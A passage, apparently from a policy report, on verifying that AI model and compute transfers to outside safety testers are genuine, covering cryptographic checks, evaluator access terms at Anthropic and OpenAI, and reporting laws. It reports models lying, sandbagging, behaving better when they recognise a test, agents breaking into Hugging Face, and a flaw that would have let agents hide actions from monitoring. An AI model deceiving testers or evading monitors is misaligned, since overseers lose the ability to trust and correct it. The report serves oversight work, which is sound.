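The enclave cost about 2.2 times as much as the same kind of processor without one, and about 48 times as much as the graphics chip. The paper gives the enclave's overhead over graphics chips as 21.7 times, but according to its price table, that figure is for the processor without an enclave. Most of the extra cost comes from not using a graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead as small as five times on graphics chips that support confidential computing, although such hardware is still hard to use for models that need many chips.

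Another problem is that the model tested may be less capable than the one deployed. To get around limited memory, the protocol lets a provider make a compressed copy inside an enclave, have the copy tested and deploy the full model. A signed statement proves that the copy came from the full model, and Schnabl and colleagues treat the copy's test result as a valid approximation of the full model's. But the full model's accuracy was 7.5 points higher, partly because of the compression and partly because it could read longer inputs. Although this gap hardly matters on a test of general knowledge, the provider would benefit from the lower score on a test of whether a model can help to build a weapon. A verifier who accepts a test of the compressed copy should at least require the full model to be tested on some of the same questions.

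The protocol requires everyone to trust the hardware's manufacturer, in this case Amazon, and to believe that nobody has broken into the enclave. Researchers have broken similar hardware before. The parties can repeat the test on several manufacturers' hardware and choose which result to trust, but then a weakness in any one manufacturer's hardware could leak the weights or the questions. The enclave also measures only what it loads, so the signed statement doesn't cover a filter on the provider's web server. Nor does the enclave check whether the test is a good one.

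Step 4 works well for a fixed list of questions, but in many tests for dangerous capabilities, an expert reads each answer before deciding what to ask next. For those tests, an enclave would have to sign every answer the tester receives, much as it does for users in step 6.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier doesn't have to trust a hardware manufacturer. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that proves that a model with committed weights produced a particular reply, without revealing the weights. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), Anthropic suggests that outside evaluators could use it, among other applications, to confirm that they are testing the model that the public gets.

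Producing the proofs takes far more computation than checking them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve needed about 72 times as much graphics-chip time as ordinary software running the same model, Meta's 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checks it in about 20 seconds.

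FlashProve can't handle more than 1,024 tokens, too few for many safety tests. Its proofs also cover a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, whereas providers normally use floating-point numbers, whose rounding can vary between runs. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic's researchers compared 192 ordinary replies with the whole-number version, and none matched its preferred token at every position. An honest provider would therefore have to serve the whole-number version to everyone or accept a looser check. Anthropic has not announced any use of FlashProve in its commercial services.

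*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) can prove that a model produced an entire reply, with up to 16,384 tokens of context. Generating the proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. A proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, so proving 20,000 such replies in a safety test would cost about $1,280. But the proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights, so the system suits models whose weights are already public.

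To reduce the work of proving, Song proposes proving only random samples of the ordinary floating-point computation. With the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Lowering this tolerance to a tenth of the tokens would raise the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and the work of proving by a factor of about 6.6.

### The strongest model and the released one

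All these methods compare a model with a declaration. Cryptography can't show that no other file exists, so if a company declares a weaker model and keeps its strongest for internal use, every hash will still match and every proof will still be valid.

Whether this matters depends on the claim. A company that says "we had this product tested" may leave its other models out. A company that says "outsiders have tested our most capable model" has made a claim about all of them, and the verifier needs evidence from the rest of the company:

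- **Compute records.** If the company's largest training run used three times as much compute as the declared model's, the verifier should ask what that run produced.
- **Internal test results.** Developers measure their checkpoints throughout training. A table of those scores would show whether the tested checkpoint was among the best.
- **A signed statement.** A senior manager can declare that on a given date no other model in the company scored higher on a named set of tests. The tests need names because a model can be the company's best programmer and only its third-best biologist.
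- **Staff.** Engineers usually know which model their colleagues prefer to use.

A company could falsify the first three, but it would have to make them agree with one another and keep its engineers quiet.

Checking that the released model is the tested one is easier, since both exist and someone can compare them. The provider should commit to a manifest before testing starts. Otherwise, it could have five checkpoints tested and present the one with the most reassuring report as the model it had always meant to release. The commitment should therefore go into a dated public log and cover every checkpoint the provider submits to any tester.

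After release, someone has to compare the manifest with what the servers are running. An enclave can do this automatically, as in step 6 above. Without enclaves, an auditor can choose a few production servers at random, watch them load the model, and hash the files. The auditor should come back at irregular intervals, because providers keep updating their models.

Repeating a three-week evaluation after every small update would be impractical. A workable rule might require a short standard test whenever the weights, the system prompt or a filter changes, and a full evaluation if the results change by more than chance would explain. The rule must also specify who may decide that a change is too small to need testing, because a provider that decides alone can make a large change in many small, untested steps.

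### A checkpoint two weeks before release

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 15 June and gives a testing institute query access to a checkpoint on 1 June.

| Date | What the institute should ask for or do | What this helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June, before the first query | A public, dated hash of the manifest, a list of the safeguards that are switched off, and a signed statement of how the checkpoint relates to the planned release and to the developer's strongest model | What the developer declared before it knew any results |
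| 1 June, after log-in | Collect 50 answers to each of 20 fixed questions | A sample for later comparisons |
| 2 to 12 June | Repeat a few of the questions every day, and require notice of any change | Whether the model changed during the test |
| 14 June | The manifest of the version that the developer will release, with a reason for every changed entry | Which test results still apply |
| After 15 June | Repeat the questions and some of the tests through ordinary customer accounts, and have an auditor hash the weights on randomly chosen servers | Whether the public gets the tested model |

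The institute can't verify the 1 June statement on its own, because it sees only the model's answers. It needs the statement so that someone with access to the company's records can check it later, and so that the developer has something to lose if the statement is false.

Suppose the daily questions show no change, but on 14 June the hash of the weights in the manifest is different. The developer explains that it trained the model for another week to make its answers more polite. This is a common last-minute change and may well be harmless.

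During the test, the checkpoint solved 120 of 400 hacking tasks, or 30 per cent. After release, the institute ran the same tasks through customer accounts, and the public model solved 168, or 42 per cent. If the two versions were equally capable, a gap this large would occur less than once in a thousand comparisons. Safeguards can't explain the increase, because the public version has more of them and they normally lower such a score. If the score had fallen, the institute could not have told whether the model had become less capable or the safeguards had lowered its score.

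The developer transferred the checkpoint it declared on 1 June, and the institute was able to test it, so that transfer was genuine. But the developer can't truthfully advertise the released model as tested. The institute should report the checkpoint's hash and the test dates, and ask for access to the released weights so it can repeat at least the hacking tests. The extra week of training evidently affected more than politeness, so the developer should also have to show why the other results still hold.

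## Judging whether testers got access they could use

A transfer is nominal if the testers had too few queries, too little time or too narrow an assignment to find what they were looking for, even if they were competent, the hash matched and the model was the one the developer declared.

The access testers need depends on what the developer later claims about the test. Three days of queries can support a claim that outsiders tried 500 known ways around a model's safeguards, but not a claim that they looked for hidden deception and found none. A verifier should therefore start with the developer's claim and work out what access testers would need to check it.

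### Six things to check

| What to check | What failure looks like | Document that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of access | Testers looking for hidden motives see only the model's answers | Access agreement, account permissions |
| Time | The clock starts before the log-ins or the data arrive | Dated log of when each item became available |
| Compute supplied | A query limit stretches the planned tests past the deadline | Test plan, query limits, usage meter |
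| Choice of questions | The developer picks the topics, and testers cannot follow up a surprise | Scope agreement and every amendment to it |
| Staff and records | Testers meet only people the developer chose and read only files it selected | Requests for interviews and files, with the replies |
| Right to publish | The developer can remove a finding, and testers may not mention the removal | Contract, list of redactions |

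A verifier should get these documents from the testers as well as the developer, because the developer might leave a refused request out of its own file.

Testers' access time should be counted from the day they received the last essential item. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, went to OpenAI to investigate. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, reprinting Reuters, reports that the work was planned for two days but took six, spread over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. A log showing six days of access would be accurate, but it would include two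 visits when they had incomplete data. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they also had more material than they could read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents with significantly worse judgement than human researchers.

A query limit can weaken a test without stopping it. Suppose testers plan to give a model ten attempts at each of 400 hacking tasks, and each attempt takes 50 queries, for a total of 200,000. If the developer allows 5,000 queries a day for eight days, the testers can make only two attempts at each task. If the model succeeds at a task one time in ten, ten attempts have a 65 per cent chance of showing at least one success, but two attempts have only 19 per cent. The testers could truthfully report that they had tried all 400 tasks, but their results would make the model look much safer than it is.

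Who chooses the questions matters most where testing methods are immature. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Testers in such a field need to be able to change direction when an early result surprises them. A developer that fixes every question in advance may pick questions it expects its model to pass.

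### What deeper access can reveal

A 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research examined scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. OpenAI trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written rules against scheming before acting. The researchers counted "covert actions", such as lying, secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, they used 26 test set-ups in more than 180 environments. The rate of covert actions fell from 13.0 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

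An outsider who saw only o3's actions would have reported a 97 per cent improvement. But the researchers could read the models' written reasoning, which often included speculation that they were being tested. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed such thoughts from the reasoning, and rarer when they added them. Part of the improvement may therefore come from models behaving well because they recognise a test. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* acknowledges that this may have distorted the results.

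The study used two kinds of deeper access. The researchers formed their suspicion by reading the model's reasoning and checked it by altering that reasoning. A tester who can only read the reasoning cannot run that check. Test awareness has also become more common, at least in some models. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), Apollo's chief executive, put the rate at 1 to 2 per cent in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and at 20.6 per cent in experimental models.

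Some risks lie outside the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint miss harm that a model does while the company is using it internally, and that many risks depend on the company's procedures and controls. Apollo offers embedded evaluations, so it has an interest in this argument, but a review of OpenAI's internal monitoring system supports it. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff from 21 July to 11 August 2026. They found a flaw that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Testers who could only send questions to a model would have had little chance of finding it.

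### METR at Anthropic

METR's early work with AI companies was informal. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes pilot evaluations with some non-public access but no formal commitment from the companies to provide it. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. He wanted them to check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.

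Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. According to a Reuters report on NDTV, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The team cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks.

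Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute them without revealing what they cover.

Most of Anthropic's evaluators do not get these terms. The company is developing three tiers:

- **First tier:** evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- **Second tier:** evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge.
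- **Third tier:** evaluators have employee-like access and similar publication rights to the second tier. METR is the only one so far.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic can stop first-tier evaluators from publishing unfavourable reports, so a favourable report from one of them is weaker evidence than the same report from METR. A verifier who hears that "independent evaluators" reviewed a model should ask which tier they were in.

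Even the top tier has critics. A month before Anthropic announced the detailed terms, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has close social ties to AI companies' staff, has too few people and holds no power that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has acknowledged the social ties, but its record is some evidence that they do not decide its verdicts. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the staff survey behind it. This does not answer the objection about revocable access, because Anthropic could end the arrangement after a similar verdict. A verifier would have to treat a sudden end as a warning sign.

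### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, similarly promised "employee-like access" on 12 September. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, and the research labs Transluce and Goodfire. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the terms at length on his Substack, thezvi.

| Assessor | Assignment | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months assessing whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Agreed claims, models and periods; approved staff |
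| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards good results | One training run; a broader review of monitoring depends on further agreement |
| Transluce | Spend six weeks examining OpenAI's alignment tests, with about eight more weeks intended for early 2027 | Selected models, documents and researchers; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
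| Goodfire | Study models' internal workings during training and help to fix faults | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

These commitments are larger than OpenAI's earlier ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes outside teams testing particular capabilities with their own methods, often on early checkpoints. The new assessors also get some of what OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If all six Apollo researchers work full time, they will have a total of about 500 working days, compared with at most 18 working days on site for the Hugging Face inquiry.

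Goodfire's assignment is hard to count as testing. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. The work may well make models safer, and Goodfire plans to publish what it learns, but OpenAI could not fairly cite it as an outside assessment of its models.

METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's team at OpenAI are the closest comparison, since each has six members. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* gives more detail on Apollo's terms.

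| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | 6 | 6 |
| Time | Ongoing, under Amodei's commitment | Four months |
| Depth | Internal systems, roughly as for risk assessment staff | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant code and data, reasoning traces, monitoring records |
| Compute | Company hardware and internal tools | The tools and compute "needed" for independent testing |
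| Questions | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Four agreed claims about subversion |
| Staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | OpenAI selects the employees; Apollo can suggest names |
| What the company withholds | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Information it can't technically provide, or that would endanger security or intellectual property |
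| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute | Two reports; redactions of confidential information, whose effects Apollo can explain |

The most important difference is that Anthropic lists what METR may not see, while OpenAI lists what Apollo may see. METR can therefore see a file that nobody thought about by default, but Apollo has to know that a file exists before it can ask for it. This matters in a search for unexpected behaviour, because the testers cannot say in advance which records they will need.

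A promise of "needed" compute is also weak. A verifier could check it only by comparing Apollo's test plan with the compute Apollo received and the requests OpenAI turned down.

### Does OpenAI's access match its promise?

Critics say it does not. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An unlisted employee with something embarrassing to report would therefore have to tell the company first, or at least let it know that she wanted to talk.

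Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The confirmation requirement has a reasonable purpose, since an engineer may be mistaken about a project she knows only second-hand. But when an employee is the only source for a fact, OpenAI can keep it out of the report by refusing to confirm it.

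Mowshowitz adds that none of the four assignments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also see the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise.

The assessors have criticised the access too. Apollo had called the pilot an ambitious first step, but on 4 December EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo considers the limits too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Transluce said that its access was not comparable to an employee's. These statements are better evidence than outside commentary because they come from the organisations that received the access.

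OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. It also says assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list.

The lack of common standards explains why terms differ between assessors, but not why access fell short of Altman's promise, which set its own standard of what an employee can see. Anthropic had no more guidance than OpenAI when it agreed to broader terms with METR a month earlier. OpenAI's prediction that access will deepen is plausible, since it went from two researchers in the summer to a team of six in the autumn. A verifier can check the prediction by comparing next year's agreements with this year's.

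A project that falls short of its promise can still be partly genuine. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced a pilot that would examine training, evaluations and internal deployment. If Apollo can properly investigate only one part of one model's training, the pilot is a genuine study of that part but only a nominal study of the rest.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make before it can safely continue. One is that its models have never attempted subversion during internal use. If OpenAI's staff had run a million sessions with a model, and Apollo read a random 10,000 without finding an attempt, Apollo could be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 300 of the million sessions contained one. If OpenAI had selected the 10,000 sessions, Apollo could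 conclude nothing about the other 990,000.

### Which limits the companies' reasons support

Companies mainly cite security, trade secrets and privacy as reasons to restrict outsiders' access. All three are serious, but each justifies some restrictions much better than others.

Anthropic argues that some safety information could help malicious actors. Evaluators can also be vulnerable to attack. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and later systematically probed its infrastructure, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. This risk is a good reason to keep weights and code on the company's own machines. In the July and August review, OpenAI gave METR and Redwood researchers its own devices, which never left the premises, and had someone accompany them on site. With such precautions, security is a much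 weaker reason to stop evaluators from reading a document that hundreds of employees can open.

AI companies worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. Reuters reported that the measures under discussion included having company staff watch evaluators work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Barring individuals seems reasonable, but barring whole organisations would do more harm, because few groups have the necessary expertise and METR already works with both OpenAI and Anthropic. Having company staff watch is less of a problem when evaluators read code than when they interview employees, who may answer differently in front of an observer.

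Cases are difficult when the same fact is both a trade secret and evidence of risk. Someone studying a model's internal workings may need to know about its architecture, which Anthropic withholds from METR. Where possible, the evaluator should see such a fact but leave it out of the public report, so that they can assess the risk without revealing the secret to competitors.

Anthropic's exclusions for customers' messages and legal advice are easy to defend on privacy grounds, but they could obstruct an investigation if an AI agent misbehaved while working for a customer. An employee who isn't involved in the case could then prepare a copy of the relevant records with the names removed. Privacy also justifies keeping testers out of Slack channels about personnel or legal matters, but not out of a channel where engineers discuss why a monitor failed.

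None of these reasons strongly supports a list of approved staff. A company can protect secrets by telling employees which topics are off limits, and the rule on formal confirmation already protects OpenAI against publication of an employee's mistake. The list mainly lets OpenAI control which employees can share their doubts with the assessors.

OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo if providing it is technically infeasible. This is the easiest reason to test, since Apollo can ask an engineer what the obstacle is and whether a partial copy would avoid it. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable. To check that, a verifier needs a list of every refusal and the reason for it.

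### Control over the report

Evaluators' freedom to publish was disputed throughout the autumn. Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Yet two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had reportedly progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, though it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

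Redaction terms differ mainly in whether evaluators may talk about what is missing. After the review of its monitoring system, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. METR and Redwood had agreed not to disclose the redactions independently. A reader of such a summary can't tell whether the company removed a password or a finding. Apollo's November terms are better in this respect because they let Apollo explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

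METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how an evaluator can document its access. METR (2025) stated that it had received redacted and unredacted drafts, along with further evidence in writing and in conversation. For a report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw the unredacted text and assessed the redactions against four criteria, including their scope. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists non-public evidence, including five passages missing from the public report, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. A verifier can use such a list to work out which conclusions rest on non-public evidence.

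Evaluators may soften a report in ways that a list of redactions doesn't show. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after feedback from OpenAI. They stood by their findings, praised the access they eventually got and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they also said that when drafting, editing and deciding on redactions, they took account of the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents. A verifier who suspects that such pressure has softened a report can ask the evaluators for the draft they first sent to the company and compare it with the final version.

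### The evaluators' own minimum terms

Evaluators have published several nonbinding proposals for minimum terms. In September 2026, more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising embedded evaluations around a developer's safety claims, which evaluators try to confirm or refute before reporting publicly on them. It warns that these evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions. A verifier can check records of release decisions for signs of that influence. If the company never discusses the evaluators' findings before deciding, the access may have been real, but the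 evaluation was of little use as a safeguard.

METR's October proposal has more detailed terms of access. METR asks developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. According to Mother Jones, METR would ideally be able to run independent experiments with access comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, including access to infrastructure and code such as the training code. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that METR's assignment there is narrower than the proposal.

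"Comparable to an employee" is a useful standard because a verifier can test it. The verifier can pick a safety researcher at the company, list the systems she can open and the colleagues she can question without permission, and compare that list with the evaluators' rights. Few employees can see everything, so the evaluators should not expect to either. But if the researcher could look into a suspicious training run in an afternoon and the evaluators would need three weeks of negotiation, their access is not comparable to an employee's.

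### Is the access limited or nominal?

Limited access allows testers to answer a narrower question than they might have liked. It becomes nominal when the developer takes credit for answering a question that the testers had no means of investigating. Five questions help to tell the two apart:

1. If the developer's claim were false, could the testers have found out? If not, the transfer is nominal for that claim, though it may be genuine for a smaller one.
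2. On what date did the testers have everything they needed, and how much of their plan could they finish after it?
3. Could they follow a surprising result to a model, file or person outside the original agreement? If they had to ask first, how often did the developer refuse?
4. Which of the developer's stated reasons supports each restriction, and would a milder restriction have protected the same thing?
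5. Could the testers publish an unfavourable finding and describe what the developer had withheld? If not, a favourable report is weak evidence, because readers would not have seen an unfavourable one.

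## Reporting and auditing that would support the test

A verifier who has to ask for every document will check few transfers, and usually only after something has gone wrong. Regulators or the public already receive some evidence under several laws and promises, though these are meant to control dangerous models, not to check transfers.

### What existing duties would reveal

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which exempts evaluation from its definition of deployment, requires large developers to publish a transparency report and a safety framework. The report must state how far outside evaluators took part, and the framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. A reader could learn from these documents that testers had access to the model, but the law does not require the developer to state which checkpoint they tested,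 how long they had, how much compute they received or which of their requests the developer refused.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The state might learn from a summary that a developer has a strong unreleased model, which would help it judge a claim that outsiders had tested the developer's best model. But the summaries are confidential and need not include compute figures, and the law gives the Office no express power to inspect the records behind them.

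The European Commission can demand far more, but only case by case. Article 91 of the EU AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*, lets the Commission ask a general-purpose model's provider for its documentation and anything else needed to assess compliance. Incomplete or misleading answers can lead to fines, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it may appoint independent experts and request access through an interface or to source code. This power has applied since August 2026.

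The Commission could therefore obtain an access agreement with testers and compare the tested model with the public one. It could not use Article 91 to question a university that received chips, or a company that only shipped them, because the article covers companies that supply general-purpose models.

In the United States, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. The accord is voluntary, although President Trump called its standards "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its four layers:

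1. The company monitors its models during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the team and the auditor.

The accord did not set dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed with the administration to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by the January date, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company can therefore meet the December deadline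 for hiring an auditor by signing a contract.

An auditor checking a company's controls under the accord might come across records of outside testers' access. The accord concerns the behaviour of models, so the auditor would have no reason to count chips that Nvidia says it has lent to a university. Each company also chooses its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord establishes no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the administration's AI task force, said in October that the government was considering how to verify safety claims itself, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

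Illinois will be the first state to require regular audits. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has substantially complied with the state's AI safety law, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version, and give the report to the state. Like California's law, the Illinois law also requires developers to disclose the role of outside evaluators, so an auditor could compare that disclosure with the access logs. The audit would not normally cover a gift of compute to another organisation.

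WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that TechNet, an industry group, objected that Illinois would make private auditors reach highly subjective conclusions. That concern is fair when an auditor has to decide whether a safeguard is good enough, but it matters much less for a transfer, where most of the questions are about dates, quantities and identifiers.

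### A transfer record

None of these duties produces a document about the transfer itself. The record below would document it, though no law requires such a record. The example is invented and involves a cloud company giving a university laboratory 50,000 chip-hours for safety tests.

| Field | Example entry | What the verifier can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Provider, recipient and data-centre operator, with any payments or ownership between them | Judge which sources are independent |
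| Thing transferred | 100 H100 chips for 500 hours | Compare the amount with the promise |
| Identifiers | Serial numbers of the chips, or a hash of the manifest if the transfer is a model | Find the same chips or model in another record |
| Dates | Promised 1 February; log-ins worked 3 March; access ended 24 March | Measure the delay and the usable time |
| Declared purpose | Testing whether an open-weight model helps with cyberattacks; hash of the test plan | Estimate how much compute the tests need |
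| Benefit claimed | Counts towards the provider's safety pledge | Know which definition applies |
| Limits | At most 20 chips per job; the provider may interrupt jobs | Check whether the plan was feasible |
| Use | Chip-hours for each type of job | Compare use with purpose |
| Results | Hash and date of the test report; decisions that followed from it | Ask for the report and match it to the jobs |

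The parties should file everything except the last two fields before the work starts. Otherwise, they could wait to see how the recipient used the chips and then state a purpose that matches. Each filing should go into a dated log, and a correction should add a new version without deleting the old one. A provider that changes "testing" to "testing and product development" in the final week may have a good reason, but the verifier needs to see the change.

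Some transfers need different entries under "use". A recipient that gets a copy of a model's weights should report which machines it ran them on, because the provider can't measure that use itself. When a company moves compute between its own departments, the two departments' records count as one source, so the company should add an outside document, such as a data centre's bill.

### When the two sides report different numbers

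In two-sided reporting, the provider and recipient each file a record without first seeing the other's figures. Tax authorities use the same method when employers and employees separately report wages.

Suppose the cloud company reports giving the laboratory 50,000 chip-hours, and the laboratory reports using 12,000. That difference alone does not show that anyone cheated.

| Possible explanation | Innocent or suspicious? | Next check |
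|---|---|---|
| The provider counted hours reserved and the laboratory counted hours used | Innocent | Ask both how they counted; look for idle time in the scheduler's records |
| The laboratory counted hours on machines with four chips each, so its 12,000 hours are 48,000 chip-hours | Innocent | Ask for the type of machine |
| The provider reported the whole grant and the laboratory reported only one month | Innocent | Compare the dates, then the next report |
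| The laboratory lacked staff or its software failed | Innocent | Read its job queue and its emails to the provider |
| The provider delivered late or kept interrupting jobs | Suspicious if it still claims full credit | Compare log-in dates and interruptions with the declared limits |
| The provider never set aside 50,000 chip-hours | Suspicious | Match the serial numbers and hours to the data centre's records |
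| The provider reported the same hours for two recipients | Suspicious | Search other records for the same chips at the same times |
| The laboratory used the other 38,000 chip-hours for work it did not declare | Suspicious | Examine the unexplained jobs and re-run a sample |
| The laboratory resold its access | Suspicious | Check who logged in and who paid the laboratory |

The verifier should first check that both sides are using the same units and dates, which takes one email to each. If the gap remains, a reliable usage meter can narrow down the possible explanations. A reading near 12,000 means the other hours were never used, so either the laboratory left chips idle or the provider withheld them. A reading near 50,000 means somebody used the hours, and the laboratory has to explain the missing 38,000. In a cloud transfer the provider usually runs the meter, so the verifier should compare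 its readings with the laboratory's job logs or with receipts signed by the hardware.

Small differences will be common, because the two sides may round numbers or treat failed jobs differently. A rule could let the parties settle differences under, say, 5 per cent themselves. Requiring an exact match would force them to agree on their numbers before filing, which would defeat the purpose of separate reports.

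### When the two sides agree

Matching reports are good evidence only if the two sides are not colluding. In the Supermicro-linked case, people at the seller and the buyer allegedly worked together. A laboratory that receives 12,000 free chip-hours may also be willing to confirm that it received 50,000, especially if it hopes for another grant.

Suppose the reports match in 90 per cent of genuine transfers. Suppose also that in nominal transfers they always match when the parties collude, and match by chance 5 per cent of the time otherwise. If the parties collude in one nominal transfer out of 20, a match is about nine times as likely in a genuine transfer as in a nominal one (90 ÷ 9.75). If they collude in half of nominal transfers, it is only about 1.7 times as likely (90 ÷ 52.5).

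Wage reports are harder to fake because employers and employees have opposing incentives. An employer can deduct wages from its taxable profit, so it would like to report more, while the employee pays tax on them and would like to report less. A rule for AI transfers could create a similar conflict. For instance, the hours that a laboratory confirms could count against the publicly funded compute it may request that year. A laboratory that signed for 38,000 hours it never received would then be able to request less public compute.

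Such a rule would not stop a shell company that does no research and wants no public compute, so the verifier still needs a source with no stake in the transfer.

### Self-certification, random audits and continuous audits

Under self-certification, the provider signs the record and the verifier normally accepts it. This takes little effort and creates a statement that the provider may later have to defend, but nobody checks it against the facts. In a random audit, the verifier picks some records at random after both sides have filed and examines the evidence behind them. In a continuous audit, the verifier tracks the chips or model throughout the transfer.

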